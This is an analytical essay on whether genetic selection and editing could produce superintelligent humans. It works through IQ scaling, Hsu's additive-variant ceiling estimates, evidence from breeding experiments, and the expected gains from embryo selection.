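# Superintelligence by Changing Human Genes or by Understanding the Algorithms of Thought

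## What is the disagreement about?

The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program does not qualify, even if it easily beats the world champion, because chess is a single domain. On a plain reading, the best mathematician alive does not qualify either.

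*SRG 4*, a post from a 2014 reading group on Bostrom's book, summarises the five possible routes to superintelligence that he described. Engineers might build an artificial intelligence (AI). They might instead scan a human brain in fine detail and simulate it on a computer, which Bostrom calls whole brain emulation. Biologists might improve human brains, chiefly through genetics. Surgeons might connect brains to computers, though Bostrom doubts that this would produce superintelligence, because implants carry health risks and the senses already move information into the brain rather well. Finally, people might organise themselves so well that a group becomes superintelligent though no member is. Brundage (2015) notes in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, that Bostrom thought AI the most plausible of the five.

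Some writers hope to reach superintelligence through genetics. Their strongest argument is that people differ considerably in intellectual ability, and much of the difference is associated with differences in DNA. The helpful variants are scattered across the population, so no one has ever had more than a modest surplus of them. An embryo with enough of them should grow into a person abler than anyone in history. Nobody would need to know how thinking works to do this, just as poultry breeders didn't need a theory of growth to breed bigger chickens. The physicist Stephen Hsu made this case in *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming* (Nautilus, 2014), where he speculated about IQs "of order 1,000". GeneSmith, the pseudonymous co-founder of a gene-editing company, made it again in *How to Make Superbabies* (2025).

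Opponents of the genetic approach answer that human brains share one architecture, and the genetic variants that differ from person to person only tune it. To get far beyond that architecture, they argue, someone has to work out what a mind does when it has a new idea, specify the procedure, and build something that runs it better. They usually compare this to flight. Selecting the fastest falcons for ten thousand years would produce very fast falcons, but much faster flight came from people who worked out lift, thrust and control and then built airplanes.

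### What an IQ score measures

The genetic argument is stated in IQ points. An IQ test includes several kinds of tasks, such as defining words, continuing number series and mentally rotating shapes. Psychologists consider the total score useful because people who do well on one kind of task tend to do well on the others. Hsu's Nautilus essay illustrates this with Project Talent, a study that tested over 100,000 ninth-graders in mathematical, verbal and spatial skills. The scores form a long, thin cloud when plotted against each other, and a pupil's position along its length summarizes much of that pupil's performance in one number. Psychologists call the common factor behind that number *g*, which an IQ test estimates.

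To turn answers into a score, the publisher gives the test to a large sample of people and scales the results so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation (SD) is 15. The SD measures how spread out the scores are. On a bell-shaped curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one SD of the average. If the sample gets 40 answers right on average, with an SD of 8, then someone with 48 right answers is one SD above average and scores 115, and someone with 56 is two SDs above and scores 130. About one person in six scores above 115, and about one in 44 scores above 130.

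An IQ is therefore a rank within a population, so a person with an IQ of 140 does not have twice as much of anything as a person with an IQ of 70. The Flynn effect, a long rise in raw test performance named after James Flynn, illustrates this. *SRG 4* puts the rise at about 3 points per decade for much of the twentieth century. At that rate, answers that earned 100 against one generation's sample would earn about 88 against a sample tested forty years later, because the later sample would do better on the same test.

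An IQ score is supposed to give a person's rank in a population, but no population is large enough for the highest scores to do so. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2024) notes in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* that one person in 10^9 is six SDs above the average, an IQ of 190, and one in 10^12 is seven SDs above, an IQ of 205. By Hsu's count, about 100 billion (10^11) people have ever lived, so a score of 205 is already too rare to expect even once in human history. An IQ of 1,000 would be 60 SDs above the average, which on a bell curve is roughly one person in 10^784. The tests reach their limits at much lower scores. In the discussion under *How to make superbabies*, one reader quoted the writer Erik Hoel's remark that most of them have ceilings, some as low as 130 or 140.

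Hsu concedes the point and makes his figure conditional on the scale still meaning something. The figure is then only a claim about DNA. A genome could hold so many extra favourable variants that, if the pattern seen among ordinary people continued in a straight line, it would correspond to such a number. This doesn't establish what a person with that genome could do.

Some evidence suggests that differences in scores still matter near the top of the human range. Hsu cites the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which identified children who tested in the top one per cent before the age of 13 and surveyed them again in middle age. The highest-scoring fifth were six times as likely as the lowest-scoring fifth to have earned a patent, and 18 times as likely to hold a doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The cutoff for the highest fifth was about one child in 10,000,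 which corresponds to an IQ of about 156. The study is a decent reason to think that a few more points would still help a very able person, but it isn't evidence of what would happen at an IQ of 205.

### Variants, heritability and polygenic scores

A genetic variant, or allele, is one of the forms that DNA can take at a given place in the genome. For example, many people have the chemical letter A at a spot where others have a G. Most of these differences have no noticeable effect, and each one that affects intelligence has only a very small effect. When Hsu wrote, the largest effect researchers had detected was less than one IQ point.

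A genetic variant's effect is additive when it sums with the effects of other variants. If one variant raises expected IQ by 0.3 points and another raises it by 0.2, a person with both gains 0.5, whatever else the genome contains. A sceptical reader of *How to make superbabies* imagined a non-additive case, in which two variants each add a point or two alone but together leave a person able to multiply twelve-digit numbers mentally and unable to tie their shoes. GeneSmith replied that most variants are additive, including those that affect intelligence, and called this one of the most widely replicated results in genetics. The replications come from people with ordinary mixtures of variants, and much of the dispute is about whether the effects would still add up in someone carrying hundreds of extra favourable ones.

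Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, in a given population and environment, that is associated with genetic differences. In a school where every pupil eats equally well, the remaining differences in height are mostly genetic, so heritability is high. If half the pupils go hungry, much of the variation in height is associated with diet and heritability drops, though nobody's genes have changed. Hsu reports that heritability estimates for IQ can likewise be much smaller in studies that include people affected by poverty, malnutrition or missing schooling. Even a highly heritable trait can change with the environment. Height is strongly heritable, yet average height rose by almost two standard deviations as diets improved.

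Benson-Tilsen writes that genetic variation explains more than 7 of every 10 IQ points. This wording is loose, because heritability describes differences among people and cannot divide one person's score into genetic and non-genetic parts. In one study listed in *SRG 4*, common variants explained about half of the variation in adults' fluid intelligence, the ability to handle unfamiliar problems. The two figures need not conflict, since common variants are only some of the genetic differences between people. Both figures apply to differences among individuals within a population and do not explain differences between population averages.

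A polygenic score predicts a trait from these variants. Researchers compare the DNA of many people with their test results, estimate a small positive or negative weight for each of thousands of variants, and then add up the weights for a new genome. The studies that *SRG 4* listed in 2014 could predict 1 or 2 per cent of the variation in IQ. Ten years later Benson-Tilsen cited a score that accounts for more than 12 per cent. That is a big improvement, but the score still predicts any one person's IQ poorly. Without genetic information, guessing that someone has an IQ of 100 typically misses by about 15 points, and a 12 per cent score only reduces the typical miss to about 14.

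Even weak polygenic scores can help in choosing among embryos. A cycle of in vitro fertilisation (IVF) yields about five embryos, according to *Superbabies*, a post on the same technology. In embryo selection, a clinic ranks them by polygenic score and implants the top one. This improves the odds of the desired trait, but none of the five is likely to have a one-in-a-million score.

### Scores without a theory of thought

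A polygenic score is a list of places in the genome with a number beside each, and it contains no description of a brain. Benson-Tilsen, who favors the genetic route, acknowledges that genetics cannot provide knowledge of capable brains "in a form usable as engineering", which would let someone build a brain from scratch. It can provide that knowledge "in a form usable as scores", which a clinic can use to identify genomes that tend to produce abler brains. He calls the approach copying nature's work, and says that human thinking itself "is not visible or understood".

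The gap between predictive and mechanistic knowledge is familiar outside genetics. A wine merchant who knows that one hillside produces better wine than another can buy well for a lifetime without learning anything about fermentation. Similarly, a geneticist with a perfect polygenic score could predict which child will someday solve a hard problem in mathematics without knowing how she will solve it.

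Another reader of *How to make superbabies* pointed out that the variant a study measures is usually just a marker, a stretch of DNA that people tend to inherit along with the variant that has the effect. Embryo selection can still work with markers, because marker and cause are mostly inherited together. But changing a marker without changing the cause has no effect, so editing requires knowing which variants are causal. Even then, an editor only needs to know that a given change raises ability, not how it alters the growing brain or how any brain arrives at an idea.

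### Three claims that are often run together

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one. The first is that selection or editing could produce people more able than any who have lived, and most geneticists in this debate need to claim nothing stronger. The second is that such people would be superintelligent. The third is that superintelligence of any kind requires a theory of creativity and insight.

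The idea of creating humans with record-breaking intelligence has support well beyond the enthusiasts. In *How to Make Superbabies*, GeneSmith calculates that 300 edits, guided by a million genomes paired with IQ scores, would give a child a stronger predisposition to genius than anyone has ever had. According to *SRG 4*, Bostrom thinks genetic technologies might produce a population whose *average* member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived. Benson-Tilsen wants many people to be seven standard deviations above the mean. He would stop there because changing the process that makes humans is risky and he sees no need to take further risks.

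If he succeeds, a person at seven SDs would probably be the ablest human so far. But Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that *greatly* exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. A commenter on *SRG 4* considered someone three SDs above John von Neumann, the mathematician whom people in this debate often use as a benchmark for the highest human ability. The commenter wrote that such a person might master any one field better than its current experts, but would lack the time and memory to be expert in all of them at once. Brundage reports that Bostrom, following the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, also suggests that the distance from a village idiot to Einstein is probably smaller than the distance from Einstein to a superintelligence. By that measure, a person at seven SDs would be only slightly past Einstein. So one can consistently expect genetics to produce the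 most able people in history and deny that they would be superintelligent.

How firm that denial should be depends on how far genetics can raise intelligence beyond the human record. *Superintelligence 5*, a later post from the same reading group, summarises Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what humans do, only much faster. An edited brain is a poor candidate because it still runs on neurons, and Bostrom expects digital components to be some ten million times faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds working together. Thousands of enhanced people might form one, but that would not make any individual member superintelligent. The extreme version of the genetic case is more plausible for quality superintelligence, the ability to do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all. Hsu imagines a person with nearly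 perfect recall, a feel for geometry in higher dimensions and several trains of thought running at once. If such a person were possible, it would be stubborn not to call them superintelligent.

Some of the disagreement is also only about what the word means. Hsu uses "super-intelligence" for ability greater than that of anyone who has lived so far, and a person could meet that definition while falling well short of Bostrom's.

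The physicist David Deutsch defends a version of the claim that creating superintelligence requires a theory of creativity. If people with enough favourable gene variants were superintelligent, the claim would be false, because their makers would have had no such theory. Anyone who accepts the claim must therefore hold that enhanced people would not be superintelligent. They can still accept that genetic enhancement works, and that it could produce a generation of people as intelligent as Einstein.

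However, someone can reject enhanced humans as superintelligences without believing that building a superintelligence requires a theory. Bostrom took a position like this in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014). He wrote that the limits of information processing in machines "far exceed those of a biological cortex however far enhanced". Yet he thought that massive amounts of hardware could to some extent substitute for deep mathematical insight, and that whole brain emulation would need very sophisticated technology but "no new deep theoretical breakthrough". He would much rather the builders understood what they were building, but he didn't think a lack of understanding would stop them.

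## How could existing human variants add up to unprecedented intelligence?

Hsu bases his speculation about IQs of order 1,000 on a calculation in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014). It puts the best possible genome about 100 standard deviations above the average, and depends on how evenly thousands of small genetic effects balance out in any one person.

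If intelligence depended on five variants, plenty of people would already have all five good ones, but with thousands of variants, nobody has close to all the good ones. Coin tosses follow the same pattern. Someone who tosses ten coins gets at least eight heads about once in 18 attempts, but someone who tosses 20,000 will almost never get even 52 per cent heads, because the lucky and unlucky tosses cancel out.

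### The ceiling, step by step

Suppose that people differ at N places in the genome, that each place has one favourable and one unfavourable variant, equally common, and that every place matters equally. A person inherits one copy of the genome from each parent and so has 2N chances of getting a favourable variant. The number of favourable variants then has the same distribution as the number of heads in 2N tosses of a fair coin.

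The average number of heads is N, and the standard deviation is √(2N)/2. The best possible genome has all 2N favourable copies, which is N more than the average. Dividing N by √(2N)/2 gives √(2N), so the best genome lies √(2N) standard deviations above the mean.

Hsu estimates that N, the number of variants that affect intelligence, is about 10,000. The average person then has 10,000 favourable copies out of 20,000, one standard deviation (SD) is about 71 copies, and the best possible genome is 141 SDs above average.

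Those are genetic SDs, which exclude the variation in IQ that has other causes, so each is less than 15 IQ points. Heritability is the genetic share of the variance, and variance is the square of the SD. If heritability is 0.5, a genetic SD is therefore 15 × √0.5, or about 10.6 points. The 141 genetic SDs then add up to about 1,500 points, or 100 SDs on the ordinary IQ scale, which gives a predicted IQ of about 1,600. Each favourable copy contributes about 0.15 points.

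As a shortcut, Hsu sets one SD at roughly √N favourable variants, which is 100, and divides 10,000 by 100 to get a ceiling of 100 SDs. This matches the longer calculation because a heritability of one half happens to cancel the 2 in √(2N). Hsu puts the heritability of general ability at 50 to 80 per cent, and at 80 per cent the ceiling would be 126 SDs.

By the same arithmetic, even exceptional people have only slightly more favourable variants than average. Hsu places John von Neumann about six SDs above average and credits him with some 600 extra favourable variants, which would give him 10,600 out of 20,000, or 53 per cent. This is probably too high, because people with extreme scores usually owe part of their position to luck outside their genes. The chance of unguided reproduction producing someone with all 20,000 favourable copies is about one in 10^6,000.

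Exceeding the highest human intelligence so far would take only a small fraction of the 10,000 extra favourable copies the model makes available. A person seven SDs above the mean, the level at which Benson-Tilsen would stop, needs about 700. So even if the model's ceiling is far too high, that would only slightly weaken the claim that genetics could produce people more intelligent than any so far.

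The estimate of 10,000 variants is shaky. Hsu derived it by comparing several thousand people in pairs and counting the places where each pair's DNA differed. A typical pair differed at about 261,000 of the places he examined. If thousands of variants affect intelligence, pairs whose scores are further apart should differ at slightly more places, and he could use the size of that increase to estimate the number of variants. He found about 40 extra differences for each standard deviation between the scores. But he estimated that random noise in his sample amounted to 50 to 100 differences, which is more than the increase he found.

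He therefore draws the weaker conclusion that N can't be much larger than 10,000, because a much larger number would have stood out from the noise. Early studies failed to find variants with large effects, which implies that there are at least thousands of small ones. The uncertainty about N matters less because the ceiling grows only with its square root. If there were 1,000 variants instead of 10,000, the ceiling would fall from 100 SDs to 32.

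### Unequal effects and unequal frequencies

Real variants differ in the size of their effects, so the large ones account for most of the differences among people, and the small ones add less to the ceiling than their number suggests. The formula still works if we replace N with an effective number of places, the square of the sum of the effects divided by the sum of their squares. This number equals N when all the effects are the same and is smaller otherwise.

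Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 places each have ten times the effect of each of the others. The effective number of places is then about 3,300, and the ceiling falls from 141 genetic SDs to 81, or from 100 SDs of measured IQ to 58. The lower ceiling is still far beyond any human.

Frequencies can matter more, because the rarer the favourable variant is at some place, the more there is to gain there. When the favourable variant has frequency p at each of N places, the ceiling is √(2N(1−p)/p) genetic SDs. The table applies this formula to 10,000 places of equal effect, with a heritability of 0.5.

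| Frequency of the favourable variant | Ceiling in genetic SDs | Ceiling in SDs of measured IQ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% at every place | 141 | 100 |
| 90% at every place | 47 | 33 |
| 99% at every place | 14 | 10 |
| 10% at every place | 424 | 300 |
| 90% at half the places, 10% at the other half | 236 | 167 |

Hsu leaves frequency out of the calculation that yields 100 SDs, "for simplicity", but argues elsewhere in the paper that unfavourable variants are usually the rarer ones. Intelligence rose greatly over millions of years of human evolution, so natural selection presumably made the helpful variants common and the harmful ones rare. He found some support for this in his data, where two people with below-average scores tended to differ at more places in the genome than two people with above-average scores, as one would expect if low scorers carry more rare variants scattered across it.

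Hsu illustrates this with a simple model in which the average person has 9,000 favourable variants and 1,000 unfavourable ones. Someone three SDs above average has 900 unfavourable ones. Removing 100 unfavourable variants is worth three SDs, so removing all 1,000 would be worth about 30, for a predicted IQ of around 550. If Hsu is right about which variants are rare, his headline number is therefore about three times too high. Thirty SDs is still five times as far above average as he places von Neumann.

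### Why the effects seem to add up

Nobody in this debate thinks genes act in isolation. *Open problems in human trait genetics*, a review of the field, says that genetic effects are obviously not truly linear. It distinguishes interaction between molecules, which is everywhere, from interaction that shows up as differences among people, which many geneticists think is small.

Twins provide much of the evidence that particular combinations of variants contribute little. Identical twins share all their DNA, while fraternal twins share about half of the variants that differ between people. If the effects of variants add up, identical twins should be twice as similar as fraternal twins. If combinations matter a lot, fraternal twins should be less than half as similar as identical twins, because two children who share half of their variants share far fewer than half of their combinations.

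Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008), in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, averaged the correlations between Australian twins across 86 traits. The average was 0.58 for identical twins and 0.29 for fraternal twins, the two-to-one ratio that a purely additive model predicts. A shared upbringing could hide the effect of gene interactions by making fraternal twins more alike. Hill and colleagues accept this possibility but think the two effects are unlikely to cancel out by chance across so many traits. From these and other data, they conclude that additive effects typically account for more than half of the genetic variance, and often nearly all of it.

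Additive effects don't always account for so much of the genetic variance. *Dominance is common in mammals and is associated with trans-acting gene expression* examined 584 traits in pigs, rats and mice for dominance, in which two copies of a variant do not have twice the effect of one. Dominance was appreciable in 425 of the traits, and in those it accounted for about a quarter of the genetic variance.

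Geneticists have several explanations for why additive effects are so prominent even though genes constantly interact. The population geneticist James Crow gave one in a 2010 paper, which Hsu quotes in his blog post *Epistasis vs additivity* (2011). Crow observed that the smaller the effects of variants are, the more nearly they add up. He compared this to treating a curve as a straight line over a short distance, by taking only the first term of a Taylor series. He thought developmental biologists see strong interactions because they study genes with large effects. Breeders study traits that depend on many small effects, and they predict the results of selection better when they ignore interactions (epistasis).

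Another explanation goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who showed that the rate at which natural selection raises fitness is approximately equal to the additive genetic variance in fitness. Hsu explains why in terms of inheritance. Suppose that ten variants help only when all ten are present. A parent with one copy of each, at unconnected places in the genome, passes the whole set to about one child in a thousand. Selection can't do much with a combination that breaks up so easily. A variant that helps regardless of the rest of the genome benefits every child who inherits it, so selection mostly works by making such variants more common. Hsu describes biology as "linear combinations of nonlinear gadgets", meaning that everyone has the same complicated machinery and people differ mainly in small, independent adjustments to it.

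Hill and colleagues add a statistical explanation, the most important one for Hsu's argument. Most variants are either rare or very common. When a variant is rare, almost everybody has one copy or none, and a straight line always fits two points. Similarly, two rare variants might interact strongly, but so few people have both that the interaction contributes almost nothing to the differences in the population.

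### What happens outside the human range

This last explanation supports the additive model as a description of living people but weakens it as a guide to people who don't exist yet. Hill and colleagues analyse a model of two places in the genome, in which the effect of a variant at one place depends on what is at the other. In a version with made-up numbers, a person with two copies of variant B gains 2 IQ points, and so does a person with two copies of variant C. A person with two copies of both gains nothing, because the effects cancel out.

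If B and C each have a frequency of 10 per cent, 88 per cent of the genetic variance is additive, according to Hill and colleagues' formula. A geneticist studying this population would find that both variants raise IQ and that a straight line fits the data well. The line would predict a gain of about 3 points for someone with all four copies, but the real gain would be zero. Only one person in 10,000 has all four, so the error would barely affect the fit.

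Selection or editing would produce people unlike any in the data. Hill (2010), in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, warns against inferring from wholly additive variance that gene effects are wholly additive too. Crow's Taylor series has the same limitation. Similarly, a farmer who has tried between 90 and 110 kilograms of fertiliser on a field may find that yield rises in a straight line, but he could not safely infer from this what 1,600 kilograms would do.

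Hsu's argument is stronger if the unfavourable variants are the rare ones. If every favourable variant had a frequency of 90 per cent, about two-thirds of people would have all four favourable copies at any two places. Geneticists can observe how those pairs work together, so removing rare harmful variants involves fewer untried pairs than combining rare helpful ones. It is still an extrapolation, since nobody has anything close to the whole set. The conditions that best support additivity also give the lower ceiling of around 30 SDs.

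Interactions between variants don't necessarily reduce the gain. According to *Estimating directional epistasis*, their effect depends on whether they have a consistent direction. Progress slows if favourable variants tend to weaken one another, because the useful variation shrinks as selection proceeds, and speeds up if they tend to strengthen one another. Hansen (2013) argues that systematic interactions can matter a good deal for selection, contrary to what he describes as the consensus that their effects are small and temporary. In the breeding simulations in *Using deep learning models as a genetic architecture*, two models with complicated interactions produced more progress than the purely additive model. A third model, also built with a neural network, produced the least progress because it lost genetic variance quickly.

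A variant's effect may change as the rest of the genome changes. *Epistasis Is a Major Determinant of the Additive Genetic Variance*, a study of the monkeyflower, found that the average effect of a variant depended heavily on the rest of the genome, and predicts that these averages will shift throughout a programme of selection. Breeders can cope with this because they measure each new generation before choosing again. Someone who made 10,000 changes at once would have to rely on effects measured in people with ordinary genomes. The history of breeding may therefore give Hsu only limited support.

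### Maize and chickens

The longest selection experiment began in Illinois in 1896. Researchers started with a single population of maize and bred some lines for more or less oil in the kernel, and others for more or less protein. The starting plants had 4 to 6 per cent oil and 8 to 12 per cent protein. After 100 generations, according to *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection*, the high-oil lines had 20 per cent oil and the low-oil lines 1 per cent, while the high-protein lines had 32 per cent protein and the low-protein lines 4 per cent.

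Crow put the difference between the high-oil and low-oil lines at 32 times the original standard deviation. On the percentages above, the high line accounts for about 15 of the 19 points of difference, so it has moved roughly 25 SDs from where it started. That is four times the distance between an average person and von Neumann.

The genetics of the maize also fit Hsu's picture. Hill reports that researchers crossed the high and low lines at generation 70 and looked for the places in the genome responsible for the difference. They found about 50, none with a large effect, and the effects were essentially additive. This is the best answer to the worry about extrapolation, because the effects stayed additive in plants far outside the original range. But the trait was the oil content of a seed, which may be much simpler than thinking.

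Hill notes that variants in the original population supplied most of the gain, but that new mutations must have supplied some of it. *Dearth of polymorphism associated with a sustained response to selection* reports a similar result in flour beetles. Over 130 generations of selection for heavier pupae, their weight kept rising while their genetic variation declined only slightly, and new mutations were the best explanation. Hsu's calculation uses only existing human variants, so the animal and plant records somewhat overstate what such variants could do alone.

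The low lines of maize eventually stopped declining in oil and protein. The low-oil line had almost no oil left to remove or even measure. The low-protein line seems to have reached the least protein with which a seed can survive. According to *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding*, a review of crop breeding, researchers had earlier reversed selection in the low lines, at generation 48, and the plants responded rapidly, so they still had plenty of genetic variation. A population can therefore reach a biological limit long before it runs out of variants.

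Broiler chickens, which are raised for meat, have changed faster. The Nautilus essay uses them as its main illustration and cites a 2014 study by Zuidhof and colleagues, who compared birds from strains left unselected since 1957 and 1978 with birds from 2005. The growth rate at 56 days rose by more than 400 per cent between 1957 and 2005, according to the summary in *Role of nutritional and metabolic status on the pullet to hen transition*. Another review, *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude*, gives the weights for those years as 0.90 and 4.20 kilograms. The later birds also needed only 1.9 kilograms of feed per kilogram gained, compared with 2.9 for the earlier ones.

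Better feed doesn't explain most of this. Hill describes trials of old and modern birds on both old and modern diets. In one trial, birds from 2001 reached 3.95 kilograms at eight weeks, while the 1957 strain reached 0.81 kilograms on the same diet. At least 80 per cent of such differences were attributed to genes.

Hsu can also point out that probably no wild chicken ever laid eggs as often as a modern farm hen, which lays nearly one a day compared with about one a month for wild chickens. But the comparison with intelligence has a weakness, because an IQ score is only a rank. It can't show that one person is four times as intelligent as another, in the way that weight can show that a bird is four times as heavy as its ancestors.

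### Harms and slowdowns

Muscle in broilers grew faster than the heart and lungs that supply it with oxygen. The shortage of oxygen can lead to ascites, an often fatal build-up of fluid in the abdomen. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* (Tallentire, Leinonen and Kyriazakis, 2018) also links fast growth to muscle and skeletal disorders and to organ failure. Cattle bred for milk became less fertile.

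Such damage results partly from what breeders chose to measure. Hill reports that broilers' leg strength and survival both improved once breeders began selecting for them as well as for weight. *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality*, a review of the strain on the birds' circulation, likewise cautions against concluding that fast growth inevitably causes the heart or blood vessels to fail. Still, poultry breeders learned about the side effects by producing large numbers of unhealthy birds, which is an uncomfortable lesson for human enhancement.

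The gains in broilers may now be nearly over. Tallentire and colleagues modelled how much a bird can eat, how well it digests its food, and how it divides the energy between growth and other uses. A modern broiler takes about 34 days to reach a slaughter weight of 2.2 kilograms, and they calculated that a bird at the apparent biological limit would take only 1.2 days less. Eight years earlier, Hill was more optimistic, noting that weight had continued to rise at a similar rate through the 1990s. Industry figures have since shown daily weight gain improving more slowly, though Tallentire and colleagues think this is partly because breeders have turned to other goals.

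Racehorse speed is the usual example of a trait that has resisted selection. Breeders have valued speed for centuries, and it is partly heritable, yet *Racehorses are getting faster* (Sharman and Wilson, 2015) describes a series of earlier studies that found little or no improvement. Some researchers had concluded that the horses had reached a genetic limit.

The better data are less discouraging. The Conversation's *Family trees could pin down why racehorses are getting faster* describes the 2015 study, which covered more than 616,000 British races between 1850 and 2012. Sprinters got faster by about 0.11 per cent a year over the last 15 years of that period, but Sharman and Wilson found that the best horses seemed to be levelling off at middle and long distances. Their larger analysis, *Genetic improvement of speed across distance categories in thoroughbred racehorses* (2023), used 692,534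 records from 76,960 horses and found genetic improvement at all distances, though it was slower in longer races.

Racehorses are still improving, but only by a tenth of a per cent a year, whereas chickens have quadrupled in weight. One possible reason is that thoroughbreds have few ancestors. Their studbook has been effectively closed to outside horses since 1791, and more than 80 per cent of the gene pool comes from 31 founders, according to *Demographic change and selection patterns in thoroughbred racing horses*. Speed on the track also has low heritability, and the researchers suggest in a University of Exeter statement on the 2023 study that breeders may choose less accurately than people assume. These obstacles would be weaker for human intelligence, which is more heritable and varies in a much larger and more diverse population.

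A chicken can get heavier by growing more muscle, at least for a while, but a horse can't run much faster unless its muscles, lungs, heart, tendons and stride all improve together. Intelligence might be like weight or like speed in this respect, and we can't tell which from the breeding record.

### A predicted IQ of 1,700

A supporter of genetic enhancement went further than Hsu, claiming in an internet forum that the human gene pool already contains enough additive variance to create a person with a predicted IQ of around 1,700. A reader asked for the calculation, and asked why IQ should behave like the weight of chickens and not like running speed, which the body seriously constrains.

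The writer's reply didn't include a calculation, but the formula above gives a similar number. An IQ of 1,700 is about 107 SDs above average. With equal effects, equal frequencies and a heritability of 0.5, reaching it would take roughly 11,400 places in the genome, slightly more than Hsu's 10,000. The claim is much the same as his and depends on the same generous assumptions about frequency and additivity.

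The writer conceded the reader's main point. The writer replied that it was not clear anyone could create a person with an IQ of 1,700 "in a meaningful sense", and that serious constraints, such as the size of the birth canal and the energy a brain consumes, would probably appear well before that. The writer suspected that even an IQ in the 300 range would need changes to other aspects of human nature. An IQ of 300 is 200 points above average, and the original claim was for a gain of 1,600, so by the writer's estimate other limits would start to matter after about an eighth of the gain that the genetic arithmetic allows.

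## How much could selection or editing deliver with present knowledge?

Embryo selection is the only genetic method that parents can already use to raise a child's expected IQ, and it adds a few points. The methods that might add 50 points or more all depend on steps that researchers have shown only in animals or not at all.

### Choosing the best of n embryos

Embryos from one couple vary less than unrelated people do. Each parent passes on a random half of their own genome, so the embryos scatter around the parents' average with about half the genetic variance of the population. Halving the variance divides the SD by √2. The expected gain from implanting the embryo with the highest polygenic score is therefore about

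i(n) × r × 15/√2 IQ points,

where n is the number of embryos and r is the correlation between the score and IQ. The factor i(n) is the average height, in SDs, of the highest of n random draws from a bell curve.

For ten embryos, i(n) is 1.54. A score that explains 10 per cent of the variation in IQ has a correlation with IQ of √0.10, or 0.32. The expected gain is 1.54 × 0.32 × 10.6, or about 5 IQ points more than implanting one of the ten at random. The table gives the gain for other numbers of embryos and better scores.

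| Embryos | i(n) | Score explains 10% | Score explains 33% | Score explains 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.9 | 7.1 | 11.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.2 | 9.4 | 14.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8.4 | 15.3 | 23.8 |
| 500 | 3.04 | 10.2 | 18.5 | 28.8 |

The 33 per cent column is roughly the best that a score built from common variants could do on existing tests, according to Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on data from 2016 and 2017. The 80 per cent column is for a perfect genetic score, with heritability at the top of Hsu's range.

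In his 2014 Nautilus essay, Hsu forecast that parents choosing among ten or so embryos could raise their child's IQ by 15 or more points. By the formula, an average gain of 15 would need a score that explains about 84 per cent of the variation, which is more than Hsu thought genes account for. A lucky couple's best embryo might exceed their average one by that much, but a typical couple's best of ten would not, however good the score became.

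Carl Shulman and Bostrom published more careful estimates in the same year. They assumed that the predictable part of IQ would vary among a couple's embryos with an SD of 7.5 points, so choosing the best of two embryos would gain 4.2 points, the best of ten 11.5, the best of 100 18.8 and the best of 1,000 24.3. An SD of 7.5 requires a score that explains half the variation in IQ. The score that Benson-Tilsen cites explains about a quarter as much, so for now the gains are about half as large as those estimates.

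Each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain. *How to Make Superbabies* puts the gain at about 2 points for two embryos, 6 for ten, 10.5 for 100 and 11.5 for 200. Those figures imply a score that explains roughly 15 per cent of the variation. After 100 embryos, the next has only a 1 in 101 chance of scoring higher than all of them, and if it does, it will probably be by very little.

Real clinics get less than the formula predicts, because the best embryo may not survive freezing and the second-best may fail to implant. Branwen modelled these losses with records from two groups of IVF patients. With the best score available in 2016, choosing among ten embryos should have gained about 3 points, but the model estimated a gain of 0.39 points for one group and 0.68 for the other. A score that explains 12 per cent of the variance would roughly double those gains, to about one point. Younger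 women who produce many eggs would do better.

Companies advertise larger gains. According to *How to Make Superbabies*, a startup named Heliospect has been offering to raise a child's IQ by about 3 to 7 points. By the formula, a gain that large is possible for couples with many healthy embryos, but this is the company's claim, and no customer could check it. If siblings' IQs have a correlation of about a half, they differ by 12 points on average, so a 5-point gain couldn't be detected in any one family. To detect it, someone would have to test many selected children years after birth and compare them with children from unselected embryos.

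### Why scores do worse among siblings

A polygenic score can predict differences between families without predicting which of two siblings will be abler. Suppose a variant makes adults more patient, and patient parents read to their children more. Children who carry the variant will tend to have parents who carry it too, so they will do better on tests, and researchers will give the variant a positive weight. But a couple would read just as much to a child from any of their embryos, so choosing the embryo with the variant would not improve that child's test results. Any benefit would go to the child's own children.

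Social history can produce similar misleading associations. If a variant is common in a region with good schools, it will appear to raise test scores. Researchers adjust for broad patterns of ancestry, but subtler ones may remain. Comparing siblings removes both problems, because chance determines which sibling inherits which variant.

The largest genetic study of educational attainment, published in 2022, measured how much these things matter. The effect of a score that predicts years of schooling was 0.556 times as large among siblings as in the general population. For a score that predicts cognitive performance, the ratio was 0.824. Multiplying by 0.824 lowers the expected gain in the worked example from 5.2 points to about 4.3.

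Readers of *How to Make Superbabies* argued about these ratios, partly because there are two ways to state them. An effect 0.824 times as large explains 0.824², or 68 per cent, as much variance. The right factor for gains from selection and editing is 0.824, because those gains depend on the size of the effect. One reader worked instead from the variance explained by the cognitive score's direct effects, which he took to be about 5 per cent. That would give a gain of 3.7 points for the best of ten embryos. On either reading, selection for intelligence still works after the comparison with siblings, but its expected gain falls by between a fifth and a third. The expected gain from choosing embryos by a schooling score would fall by almost half.

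Supporters of newer scores say they are better. One participant in these discussions says that Herasight, a company that offers embryo screening, has a predictor of IQ that explains more than twice as much variance as the best ones of 2018. Because the predictor is a company's product, it needs independent testing among siblings before anyone uses its figure in the formula.

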